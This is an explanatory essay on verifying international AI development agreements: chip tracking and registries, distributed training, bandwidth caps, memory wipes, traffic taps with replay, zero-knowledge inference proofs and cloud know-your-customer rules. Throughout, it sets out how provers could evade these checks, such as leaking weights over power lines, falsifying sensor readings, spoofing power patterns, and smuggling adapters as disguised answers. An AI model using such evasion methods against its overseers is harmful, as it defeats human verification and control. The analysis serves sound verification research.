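Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. The chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor, whereas they expect secret data centres to be difficult to find, since new training methods let several small sites do the work of a large one. In the simplest version of tracking, inspectors count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. Future chips might also report their own location.

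The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, included chip tracking in Plan A, its 2026 proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, their customers and the data centres that host the chips would have to register and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell. The essay compares this to American rules for addictive medicines, which burden manufacturers and pharmacies but not most other people.

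A falling threshold weakens tracking less than searching because tracking starts from a known number of chips. Whether a violation takes 10,000 chips or eight, inspectors watch the same few factories and record the same serial numbers, while searchers have many more buildings to check each time the threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that there is no particular cluster size at which tracking stops working, though they concede that a lower threshold would make it easier for thieves to divert enough chips in transit.

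That concession matters a great deal at the scale of a single server. Suppose a registry follows 10 million new chips a year and loses track of one in 10,000. Even with that remarkable accuracy, it would lose track of 1,000 chips a year, enough for 125 eight-chip servers. Tracking can keep the number of hidden servers small, but it would have to be nearly flawless to prevent them entirely.

Secret chip factories are a more distant problem. Plants that can make frontier AI chips are currently too large and complex to build in secret. If a few older, simpler chips became enough for a violation, a small hidden plant might be able to supply them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for existing chips to fail well before that point, because even a small plant would be easier to find than the computers it supplied.

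### Chips that are already outside the records

Tracking chips from the factory doesn't cover those sold before tracking began, many of which have already left the official supply chain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, in violation of US export controls. Its median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of China's total compute and equivalent to more than 80,000 servers with eight H100s each. Indictments and investigative reporting directly support nearly 300,000, but Epoch expects the true number to be higher because much smuggling goes undetected.

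Resale listings are another source of evidence on this stock. The think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. The advertised quantities implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though the researchers warn that these data are patchy and probably unreliable.

The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips through large sites and customer records, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). This might be enough for an agreement about frontier training, because a secret project would have only a small fraction of the world's compute. But the remaining 1.5% of 20.2 million chips is about 300,000, and any eight of them could run DeepSeek V4 Pro if each had as much memory as an H200.

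These chips will eventually wear out, but a careful owner could probably keep an eight-chip server running for years after tracking began. While training Llama 3.1, Meta had about one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the server would have a fault every eight or nine months, and many faults are repairable.

### Why consumer graphics cards escape both methods

Neither tracking nor searching covers consumer graphics cards. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether such cards could produce violations, and Plan A regulates AI chips but not laptops or phones. Ordinary shops sell gaming cards to huge numbers of people, so a registry would have to follow private belongings for years. A search can't find the cards either, because a gaming computer running a language model looks the same from outside as one running a game.

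A single card can't hold the largest open models, but this exemption still covers models that trail the best by perhaps a year. Under Plan A, governments would reconsider the exemption only if consumer hardware production were on course to roughly double from its current level. According to Astral Codex Ten, that would probably happen in the mid-2030s if there is no AI-driven economic boom. Governments could then limit production through tradable permits, or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they can't train AI.

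### Pooling small machines over the internet

A developer might try to train a new frontier model by combining many small machines, each of them hard to find. The main obstacle is communication, because in ordinary training all the chips exchange their proposed changes to the weights after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model with 671 billion weights would take 5,000 years to train this way over typical home connections, which upload about 60 megabits a second.

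DiLoCo, a method Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer. Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites average their changes. This cuts traffic up to 500-fold with only a small loss of quality, and compressing the changes cuts it further. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, and the loss of quality grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the compute, and Epoch roughly extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single data centre.

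Several groups have trained models like this. *INTELLECT-1*, from the company Prime Intellect, has 10 billion weights and took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP to train. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights, trained by participants who could join without permission. The model's test results were competitive with those of older models of similar size trained in data centres. Its training took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of DeepSeek V4 Pro's pretraining.

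The public run in *Agora* (2026) used 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP to train an 8-billion-weight model in 40 days. At 40% efficiency, 22 H100s could have done the same work in the same time, and they would fit in three servers. For a small project, pooling chips is much more trouble than renting a few machines.

Epoch estimated in December 2025 that the largest models trained over the internet used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models. Their training compute had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier models, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch doubts that they will, mainly because the organisers would struggle to gather enough hardware. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, had 280,000 graphics processors at its peak, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). Epoch estimates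 that a network that fast could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is enough to train GPT-4 but well short of what today's frontier models use.

Instead of relying on volunteers, a state or a rich company could buy AI chips and spread them across separate sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models such a project, assuming ordinary broadband, up to two years of training, and at most 16 H100-equivalents per site, the registration limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

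| Training compute | Sites | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | $441 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

These figures already allow for the inefficiency of scattered training, but the models would still be worse than ones trained in a data centre with the same compute. Each site has too little memory for a model of the ideal size, so the developer has to train a smaller one for longer. Rahman estimates that the project with 10^26 FLOP would produce a model no better than a data centre could make with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The larger results are also uncertain, because they rely on experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion weights.

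Scattering the chips hides them from satellites but makes the project easier to discover in other ways. Someone has to install and repair the servers at every site, and each of those people could report it. An inspector who finds one site may find evidence that leads to the others. Rahman therefore recommends whistleblower rewards, chip registries and short-notice inspections. Rahman expects monitoring internet traffic to help little, because each site would need less than 40 megabits a second and could disguise its traffic pattern. A small team fine-tuning an open model on one server avoids this trade-off, because both its hardware and its staff are easy to hide.

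Astral Codex Ten reports an AI Futures Project estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. Even a government that could enlist that many devices couldn't do so secretly. This is a good reason to leave laptops and phones out of rules on frontier training, but it doesn't apply to someone who already has a finished model.

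Reinforcement learning on a finished model is easier to spread out than pretraining, because much of the work consists of generating attempts, which separate machines can do with slightly outdated weights. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to train a 32-billion-weight model this way. Inference can be even easier to spread out, because agents working on separate tasks don't need to communicate with one another. At the speeds Nodul measured, an operator could run 1,000 agents on 34 pairs of H200s, with each pair in a different building. Running 100,000 would take more than 3,300 pairs, and buying, housing and repairing them would probably involve too many people to keep the operation secret.

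## Checking that declared data centres only run approved models

Inspectors can enter a declared data centre, count its chips and attach equipment to its cables. Suppose an agreement allows declared sites only to run models that have passed safety tests. The verifier must then determine which weights the chips are using and whether anything is changing those weights.

Writing the list of approved models is easy. It can consist of one hash per model, because changing a single weight changes the hash, and a developer can publish the hash while keeping the weights secret. Checking that thousands of chips run only the models on the list is much harder. Researchers have proposed four methods that work from outside the chip: bandwidth limits, memory wipes, network taps with replay, and zero-knowledge proofs. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed agreement, discusses all four. Chips could also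 enforce the list themselves, but that would require trusting the chips.

### Limits on bandwidth between racks

A large training run divides its data among many racks, which are cabinets of closely linked chips, and the racks have to exchange gradients after every step. Racks that serve customers don't need to do this, because one customer's answer doesn't depend on another's. A verifier could therefore cap the traffic between racks at a level that lets text through but not gradients, as Kulp and colleagues proposed in 2024. The verifier would only need to count bytes, so the content would stay private.

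Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate that training needs far more network traffic than inference. If a training step takes ten seconds for a model the size of DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights, each copy of the model has to send 1.3 TB of gradients and receive the same amount, for a total of about 260 GB a second. A rack of 72 chips running inference on the same model needs about 1.4 MB a second, even if each chip produces 10,000 tokens a second.

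Most AI data centres have a fast "backend" network for exchanges between racks and a "frontend" network for prompts, answers and files. Plan A would remove the backend. The frontend can often carry gradients too, so it would need a bandwidth limit, perhaps 10 MB a second for each rack. The table shows how long different transfers would take at that speed.

| What crosses the link | Size | Time at 10 MB/s |
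|---|---|---|
| Update to a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight | 1 TB | 28 hours |
| The same update, compressed as in the Covenant-72B training run | 27 GB | 46 minutes |
| Adapter with 8 billion weights, at two bytes per weight | 16 GB | 27 minutes |
| Small adapter | 1 GB | 100 seconds |
| 100 million tokens of training text, at two bytes per token | 200 MB | 20 seconds |

Ordinary pretraining would be impractical, because each ten-second step would involve a wait of more than a day for its update. Training methods designed for slow connections would slow down less. The participants in Covenant-72B's training exchanged compressed updates only once every 30 steps. With ten-second steps, a rack using that method would compute for five minutes and then transmit for 46 minutes, so the limit would slow it about tenfold. That run combined only about 20 copies of the model,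 and nobody knows whether the method would still work well with the thousands that a frontier data centre would need to combine.

The limit barely slows fine-tuning, because the training text enters in seconds and the finished adapter leaves in minutes. If the whole job fits in one rack, nothing else has to cross the link. A rack of 72 B300s has 20.7 TB of memory, which is far more than adapter training needs. It is also not much less than the 25.6 TB that the standard recipe needs to change every weight of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

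Sarbakysh and Moskvin, whose project MIRI supervised, also tested the idea on two rented machines with two A100 chips each, using software that counted the traffic between the machines. Training every weight of Llama 3.1 8B across both machines produced 2 to 3 GB a second, while answering questions with Llama 2 70B produced about 10 kB. Image generation came closest to the 1 MB/s limit they proposed, with peaks of about 700 kB when requests arrived every two seconds. Training with the low-communication method DiLoCo, with an exchange every 500 steps, cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the exchanges came in bursts of 150 to 200 MB a second and still set off the alarm.

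The test used only four chips, a small sample of how data centres behave, and the monitoring software ran on the prover's own machines, where the prover could easily falsify the software's reports. The engineering firm Amodo Design has built a prototype that puts the limit in separate network processors, which should be harder to tamper with. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test adapters or reinforcement learning, and warn that the limit may not work against either.

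The limit also slows the loading of approved models. At 10 MB a second, loading the 0.8 TB of V4 Pro would take 22 hours. One remedy is to send weights first to a server that the verifier trusts, which would check them against the approved list and then pass them on at full speed. A byte counter can't enforce the list by itself, because it can't distinguish one model's answers from another's.

### Wiping memory

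A rack cut off from its neighbours can still gradually change the weights it holds. Memory wipes are meant to undo those changes. At regular intervals, the operator erases everything stored in the rack, proves that the erasure happened, and reloads the approved weights from a trusted source.

For this proof, the verifier fills all of the rack's memory, whose size it knows, with random-looking data that no program can compress, leaving no room for anything else. It then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and times the replies. A rack that had kept a secret file would be missing some of the data and would have to fetch or recompute it, which would delay its reply. According to Cankaya's MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, local memory answers in roughly 100 billionths of a second, a neighbouring machine takes at least ten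 times as long, and even the fastest solid-state drives take longer still. Nobody has yet shown that a probe on the network can measure these differences reliably between one server and the next.

Amodo Design's first test suggests that wiping a whole rack takes about 24 hours, so daily wipes would leave no time for useful work. The wipe also appears to miss about 110 TB per rack, enough to hold more than 130 copies of V4 Pro at 4 bits. Most of this is spare capacity that solid-state drives hide from the server. The obvious fix is to keep the drives outside the rack. Cankaya expects that wiping only the fast memory would take tens of minutes. A half-hour wipe each day would take up 2% of the rack's working time.

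Wipes and bandwidth limits reinforce each other. At 10 MB a second, no more than 864 GB can enter a rack in a day, so a developer can't restore a large training run's full state after each wipe. But fine-tuning can finish before the next wipe. The fine-tuning example in the section on hardware, which trained V4 Pro on 100 million tokens, ran for two and a half hours on eight H100s. Wiping after every hour of work would interrupt it, but would take up a third of the rack's time.

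### Network taps and replay

To find out which model produced an answer, a verifier has to examine the answer, or at least have a trustworthy machine examine it. Cankaya describes a system that does this without the prover's data leaving the building. The system follows each response through five steps.

1. A tap on the rack's frontend cable copies the traffic, hashes it in small groups of packets, and sends the hashes to both parties. The tap can't interpret what it copies.
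2. The prover stores the traffic and keeps a record of which hashes belong to which request.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover feeds the matching traffic into an isolated group of computers on the site, along with the settings needed to repeat the work.
4. Those computers check the traffic against the hashes, run the declared model on the recorded prompt, and compare the result with the recorded answer.
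5. They check that the model is on the approved list and release only a verdict.

A prover that can't produce the matching traffic fails the check outright. If the traffic matches but the model gives a different answer, the declaration may be false or a machine may have made an error, so the parties have to investigate. They need to agree in advance how to do this. Otherwise a cheating party could dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, or a single faulty chip could end the agreement.

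The isolated computers handle confidential prompts and code, so each side has reason to distrust the other's hardware. It is nearly impossible to prove that a processor is harmless. Researchers have sabotaged chips by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that is very hard to see even with an electron microscope. Cankaya therefore proposes using at least three groups of computers, supplied by the prover, the verifier and a third party. All the groups receive the same data, and they release a verdict only if they all agree. Both sides then need to trust only simple optical parts such as fibre splitters, which are strands of glass fused together and contain no circuits.

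The taps follow the same principle, since the prover can recompute every hash and confirm that the verifier's device sent nothing else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* also proposes a gateway that removes information hidden in the timing or headers of packets. Its designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

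Replay must also account for rounding. Chips round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, which occasionally changes the word the model produces. A cheater could use such differences to disguise a violation. Cankaya's solution is to record everything that affects the order: the type of chip, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and the number of requests processed together. Only this last number changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has exactly reproduced the output of a model with 4 billion weights, but the software that imitates the original chips is still slow.

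Other methods tolerate small rounding differences. *TOPLOC*, for example, makes compact hashes of a model's intermediate results, designed so that rounding barely affects them. In its developers' tests, it detected every unauthorised change to the model, prompt or precision across several types of chip, with no false alarms.

A determined prover might bypass the tap by sending signals over power lines or by radio. Cankaya thinks shielding and jamming could keep such leaks below kilobits a second. At one kilobit a second, the weights of a trillion-weight model would take about 250 years to leak, but a 1 GB adapter would take only three months. The verifier's own computers need even tighter control, because an important algorithm can be described in very little data.

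### How much a random sample can rule out

Replaying every response would need as many chips as the data centre itself has, but a verifier can replay a random sample instead. As in Shavit's chip inspections, if a fraction p of responses are violations, the chance that n random checks all miss them is (1 − p)^n. According to Cankaya, 300 clean checks show with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of responses are false, and 3,000 show that at most 0.1% are, whatever the size of the data centre.

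But a small share of a large data centre's work can still be a large amount. Cankaya gives the example of a site with 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. About 11,000 checks that found no violations would show that less than 0.028% of the responses broke the rules, which could still mean almost 5 million violations a day.

To limit the number of violations, the verifier has to check a fixed share of all responses. Suppose the replay computers have 1% of the data centre's computing power and need ten times as much computation per response, because they have to imitate different chips. They can then check one response in 1,000. The chance that a prover produces N forbidden responses without being caught is 0.999^N.

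| Forbidden responses | Chance that none is checked |
|---|---|
| 300 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |
| 10,000 | less than 0.01% |

This closes much of the gap that bandwidth limits leave for fine-tuning. A response of 10,000 tokens is about 20 kB, so smuggling out a 1 GB adapter disguised as customers' answers would take 50,000 of them. The approved model could not reproduce those answers, and the replay computers would almost certainly check at least one. But someone who needed only a few hundred answers from a forbidden model would probably escape detection. Whether that matters depends on what the answers are for. A 26% risk of being caught at this scale may still deter a government that fears exposure.

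### Telling training from inference

Replay can confirm that a given program produced a given output, but the program might be doing training. If the verifier's computers can read the code, they could try to classify it as training or inference. By Rice's theorem, no method can do this correctly for every program, and a prover could write deliberately confusing code. It is simpler to approve the inference software along with the weights and reject everything else.

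Reading the code also exposes the prover's secrets. Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose avoiding this with a method they call compartmentalisation. The prover commits to fixed weights and inference code, and must then be able to reproduce every output using only those, a small input and a limited amount of computation. A million tokens of text take up only about 2 MB, so the limits can be tight without hindering ordinary use.

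A pretraining run can't fit into compartments that small. Training on a trillion tokens takes about a million times as much input as a million-token request, and at least a million times as much computation. The prover couldn't get around this by training one small step at a time, because each step starts from the weights the last one produced rather than the fixed weights, so the new weights would have to count as input. For a model the size of Kimi K3, the weights and optimiser state come to 10 to 20 TB, which is 5 to 10 million times the 2 MB allowance.

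The margins are much smaller for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens takes only about 100 times as much input and 300 times as much computation as a million-token request. An adapter's records are far smaller than a full model's, and a job with a small enough dataset might fit inside the limits. Compartmentalisation would then have to rely on the list of approved software to exclude the job.

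Sensors are a cheaper but less reliable alternative. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) try to recognise training from measurements such as a chip's power draw, temperature and memory use. Most of these figures come from the chip itself, so its owner could falsify them. Measuring power from outside the chip helps only a little, because the owner may be able to write software that controls the pattern of power use. In one informal test, an AI model wrote a working training program whose power draw over time traced the outline of a reclining man.

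### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the isolated computers. With one, the prover can show that an approved model produced an answer without revealing the weights to anyone. The prover publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash. For each answer the verifier selects, the prover computes a proof from the weights, the prompt and the answer. The verifier checks the proof using only the commitment, the prompt and the answer. If the answer came from other weights, the check fails, except with negligible probability.

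Checking a proof can take much less computation than repeating the work. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, and a matrix product is easier to check than to compute. To test whether A × B = C, a verifier can pick a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr. For n × n matrices, this takes about n² steps instead of the usual n³, and a wrong C almost always gives a different result. This method, called Freivalds' algorithm, relies on exact arithmetic, but AI chips constantly round their results. Proving each rounding step adds a lot of work, so most proof systems use a version of the model that works with whole numbers.

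Even so, proofs have taken a lot of compute. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-weight model. VerInf, a later system, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the much larger Llama 4 Maverick, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

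On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a much faster system that it built with researchers at the Swiss university EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. Customers could use it to check that a service hasn't substituted a cheaper model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says such proofs could also help to verify compliance with "AI pacing requirements". One use the company proposes is helping regulators who want providers to serve only approved models.

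Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the main measurements for FlashProve, which was tested on a 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion for each token. FlashProve can prove about 110 tokens a second on one H100, so the 1,000 tokens that took VerInf 14.3 hours would take about nine seconds. The chip doesn't need enough memory to hold the whole model, because FlashProve loads the weights from the server's ordinary memory a few layers at a time. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 seconds with 24 threads or 21 seconds with one. The prover takes 39 minutes to commit to the weights and has to do so again after about 16 million requests.

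Making the proofs takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much chip time as vLLM needs to process the same text. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, notes that this comparison is with prompt processing, in which a model processes many tokens at once. Generating an answer one token at a time takes more chip time per token, so the relative overhead would be lower for a service that mostly generates text.

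In an informal test in 2026, another experimenter reported that proving a single output token took over a million times as long as producing it. This figure isn't directly comparable with FlashProve's, so the ratio between them doesn't measure how fast the field is improving. The informal test proved the exact rounded arithmetic that AI chips perform, while FlashProve proves a whole-number version of the model. Switching to whole numbers made the informal proofs about ten times faster. The test also used tiny models and short inputs, so the fixed work of making a proof took up a large share of the proving time. FlashProve spreads that work over a very large model and up to 1,024 tokens.

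Checking only a random sample of the work might make either overhead tolerable. The next table assumes that proofs or replay may use up to 1% as much computing power as the data centre's normal work.

| Method | Overhead | Share of work checked | Forbidden items needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with imitated chips | 10 times | 1 response in 1,000 | 3,000 responses |
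| FlashProve | 95 times | 1 request in 9,500 | about 28,000 requests |
| Informal test | 1 million times | 1 token in 100 million | 300 million tokens |

FlashProve can't yet do this job in a real data centre. It handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, while coding agents often use many thousands, and it works only with mixture-of-experts models. The model must also always pick its most likely next token, while most services choose partly at random. Ticong reports that the developers checked 192 answers from an ordinary version of Maverick, and none matched the whole-number version's choices at every position. A data centre would have to switch to whole-number inference or accept a looser check that allows some deviations. In the informal test, such deviations could carry about 0.3 bits of hidden information per token.

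Security is another concern. Anthropic used Lean, a language for computer-checkable mathematical proofs, to show that a slow reference verifier accepts only valid proofs. The fast verifier has no such guarantee, though the two agreed in every test. Infobae reports that the time it takes to make a proof might also reveal something about the weights. The model's architecture is also public. These limits are reasonable for a research prototype, but a government relying on it to police a rival would want them fixed.

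Developers have commercial reasons to fix some of these problems. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that provable inference would also help a company detect insider tampering with its model. For training, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes proving that a run followed its declared procedure, with an overhead low enough to be practical for frontier developers. If this works, an agreement could permit declared training within agreed limits instead of banning it from monitored sites.

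### Reinforcement learning under a permit for inference

All these methods depend on a clear distinction between running a model and training it. Reinforcement learning blurs this distinction because the model first attempts problems, which is ordinary inference, and its weights change only afterwards.

Generating the attempts takes most of the chip time. In the earlier example, V4 Pro wrote 1.6 billion tokens while practising on 10,000 problems. Training on those tokens would take about 14 H100-days at 40% efficiency. Writing them would take about 60 chip-days even at the speed Nodul measured for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a smaller and faster model. More than four-fifths of the work is therefore inference. A data centre with permission to run the approved model could do that part openly, and replay would confirm that the approved model had written every token.

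An approved list still makes this kind of training harder. Each round of learning changes the weights, and the new version isn't on the list, so the declared site can't use it to write the next round of attempts unless the verifier approves it. The developer could continue with attempts from the old version, but these become less useful as the two versions differ more. The list doesn't stop a developer from keeping the first round of text and training on it somewhere else. Screening prompts and answers for signs of such a project might help, but collections of solved problems also have many innocent uses.

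### Approving fine-tuned models

A strict list of approved models would cause trouble for ordinary businesses, many of which fine-tune open models for their own work. Every fine-tuned model and every adapter has a new hash, so the verifier would have to either test each version before a declared site could run it or allow some untested.

Looser matching doesn't solve this. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check that opens only a few randomly chosen parts of the computation, which cuts the time needed to make a proof from minutes to milliseconds. Its basic guarantee covers only models that behave substantially differently from the approved one. A model that has lost its safeguards may answer most questions exactly as before, so the faster check could miss the change that matters most to the agreement.

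The verifier could instead check how each fine-tuned version was made. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that divides a fine-tuning job into blocks and stores a hash of the results at each boundary. A customer can later choose any block and have a protected processor repeat it. AFTUNE was designed to protect customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model, but a verifier could use similar records to confirm that a new version came from an approved model and a declared dataset. The verifier would still have to decide whether the new version was safe.

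With enough engineering, taps and replay could probably enforce a list of approved weights at declared sites, and proofs might eventually do so with less risk of exposing the prover's secrets. Anyone who wanted to run a forbidden model would then have to use other chips. The AI Futures Project's most optimistic estimate is that 0.1% of the world's computing power would remain unmonitored. That share of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's tally is about 20,000, enough for 2,500 eight-chip servers, whose owners could run any model they had downloaded.

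## Identifying the customers of cloud providers

Someone who needs eight chips for a day would normally rent them from a cloud company, which offers servers by the hour and lets customers run almost any software on them. Renting creates a record that using a privately owned server doesn't, because the company knows who pays, which chips they use and for how long. Several proposals would make cloud companies check their customers on the government's behalf, as banks already do under "know-your-customer" (KYC) rules.

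### What the duty would require

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapted the American banking rules to AI. The scheme would apply to any customer whose total compute use reached a threshold. The provider would first collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and tax number. It would then identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control the company or own at least 25% of it, since a banned buyer could otherwise hide behind a shell company. After checking these details against government registries, the provider would ask what the compute was for and whether the customer planned to sublet any of it.

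After a customer signed up, the provider would watch for use that didn't fit the stated purpose, keep records of the access it granted or refused, and report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Warning signs might include being on a US export blacklist, having unexplained funding, or requesting far more compute than today's leading models need. The government could order the provider to cut off a customer, whereas an exporter can't recall a chip it has sold.

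Egan and Heim suggest starting with a threshold equal to the compute used to train GPT-4. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can convert a customer's bill into FLOP without looking at any data. Providers would warn customers at 50% and 80% of the threshold and cut off any who reached it without passing the checks. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less compute than a frontier developer or about as much.

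That gap keeps the scheme's burden low, but it also exempts nearly everyone who adapts an existing model. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some models that need little compute already raise concerns about biochemical weapons and cyberattacks. They argue that a threshold low enough to catch such models would burden industry and collect too much information to be useful. They also leave inference for later work.

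### What a provider can infer without reading customer data

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) examines what cloud providers could learn about their customers from records they mostly keep already. The simplest thing to learn is how much compute a customer used, which the provider can calculate from the number of chips, their speed and the hours of use. This total is an upper limit on the compute used for any single job, because the customer may have divided the time among several. Providers can make the estimate more precise using memory traffic, power consumption and counters on the chips.

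Heim and colleagues recommend recording how fast each customer uses compute as well as the total amount. A developer might stay below the limit on total compute at each cloud provider by training a model partway with one and then moving the unfinished weights to another. The developer would still need thousands of chips at a time, so each provider could detect the training from the rate of use.

Providers can also try to identify the kind of work a customer is doing. When Heim and colleagues wrote, a frontier training run would keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular exchanges between servers and little traffic to the internet. Commercial providers they interviewed said they often collect measurements of chip use and network traffic to improve their services. In one experiment, a classifier trained on a dataset of more than 3,000 recorded jobs distinguished ten types of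 AI model with 95% accuracy.

Classifying jobs would probably be harder in real data centres, because the researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate could be too high. If a provider screened 10,000 jobs and ten were reportable, it would wrongly flag about 500 others. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest asking customers to declare their large jobs, comparing the declarations with the measurements, and investigating unclear cases.

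None of these measures was designed for small jobs. Heim and colleagues would ignore the vast majority of workloads because they are too small. A fine-tuning job that fits on one server also has no traffic between servers to measure.

The provider also cannot see which weights a customer has loaded unless it reads the customer's code or data. The size of the download might help it guess, but a version stripped of its safeguards is the same size as the original, and a customer could disguise the size of either by adding meaningless data.

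Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples and the company trains the adapter, so the company knows which model it is changing. Heim and colleagues exclude services built on preconfigured models from their definition of a compute provider, but they say similar duties could apply to such services.

### The law so far

The United States came closest to a general KYC duty in January 2024, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The draft was based on two presidential orders. Donald Trump's order of January 2021 called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers, to make it harder for hackers to rent American servers anonymously. Joe Biden's AI order of October 2023 also called for reports on foreign customers who trained large models.

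The draft required identity checks however little compute a customer used, even on a free trial. Providers would collect each customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, source of payment and IP addresses, and would verify the identities of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. They would keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Foreign resellers would need equivalent checks, and an American provider that learned a reseller was not carrying them out would have 30 days to end the relationship.

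A provider would have to report a foreign customer's training run only if the model could help with cyberattacks and met technical conditions that the department would publish later. Biden's order used a threshold of 10^26 operations. It also required owners to report computing clusters that could exceed 10^20 operations a second, the speed of about 100,000 H100s, or 12,500 eight-chip servers.

The draft could have covered some fine-tuning. It defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, and suggested that the technical conditions for reporting might include the compute used to pretrain the model, so even a tiny fine-tuning job could have been reportable if the downloaded model had taken enough compute to pretrain. But V4 Pro's pretraining took about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The reporting duty also applied only if the provider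 knew or had reason to know about the training, and providers can't normally see which model a customer is using.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. The revocation removed the basis for the training reports but left Trump's own 2021 order in place. A week earlier, the outgoing administration had released the AI diffusion rule, which would have capped exports of AI chips to most countries. That rule exempted orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips, enough for more than 200 eight-chip servers, and its controls on model weights did not apply to open-weight models. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule.

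In January 2026, the Trump administration attached KYC conditions to sales of certain AI chips to China. According to Astral Codex Ten, chipmakers must identify their buyers and prove that those buyers identify their own customers. When the buyer is a cloud company, this appears to cover the remote users who rent its chips. Buyers must also promise to inform the US government if they disclose the weights of any model trained on the chips. As described, the conditions would still let a customer who had passed the checks run a model that was already public.

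Those conditions apply to chips sold to China. A Chinese company can also rent chips that remain elsewhere, because the Commerce Department doesn't treat cloud computing as an export (*House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, 2026). On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let the department regulate remote access to chips.

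The bill, the U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, covers foreigners who use controlled American technology over a network, if the department finds that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. Its definition includes access that results from negligence, which would give cloud companies a reason to check their customers. However, the bill contains no KYC duty or compute threshold, so the department would have to write the detailed rules. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. It was still pending in late June, when the advocacy group FDD Action published its endorsement, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

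The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on developers rather than on the companies that rent them chips. Developers must notify the European Commission when they train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

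China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires many online services to establish their users' real identities, and the large Chinese cloud companies require real-name registration. These checks don't depend on how much compute a customer uses. They identify the person renting a server but not the model they run on it.

### A small job against the thresholds

The earlier fine-tuning example used about 3 × 10^19 FLOP and took 20 chip-hours at 40% efficiency, or 80 on a more cautious estimate. Renting the chips would cost $40 to $160 at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek's researchers assumed, or $170 to $680 at the higher Russian prices that Nodul reported, about $8.50 per chip-hour.

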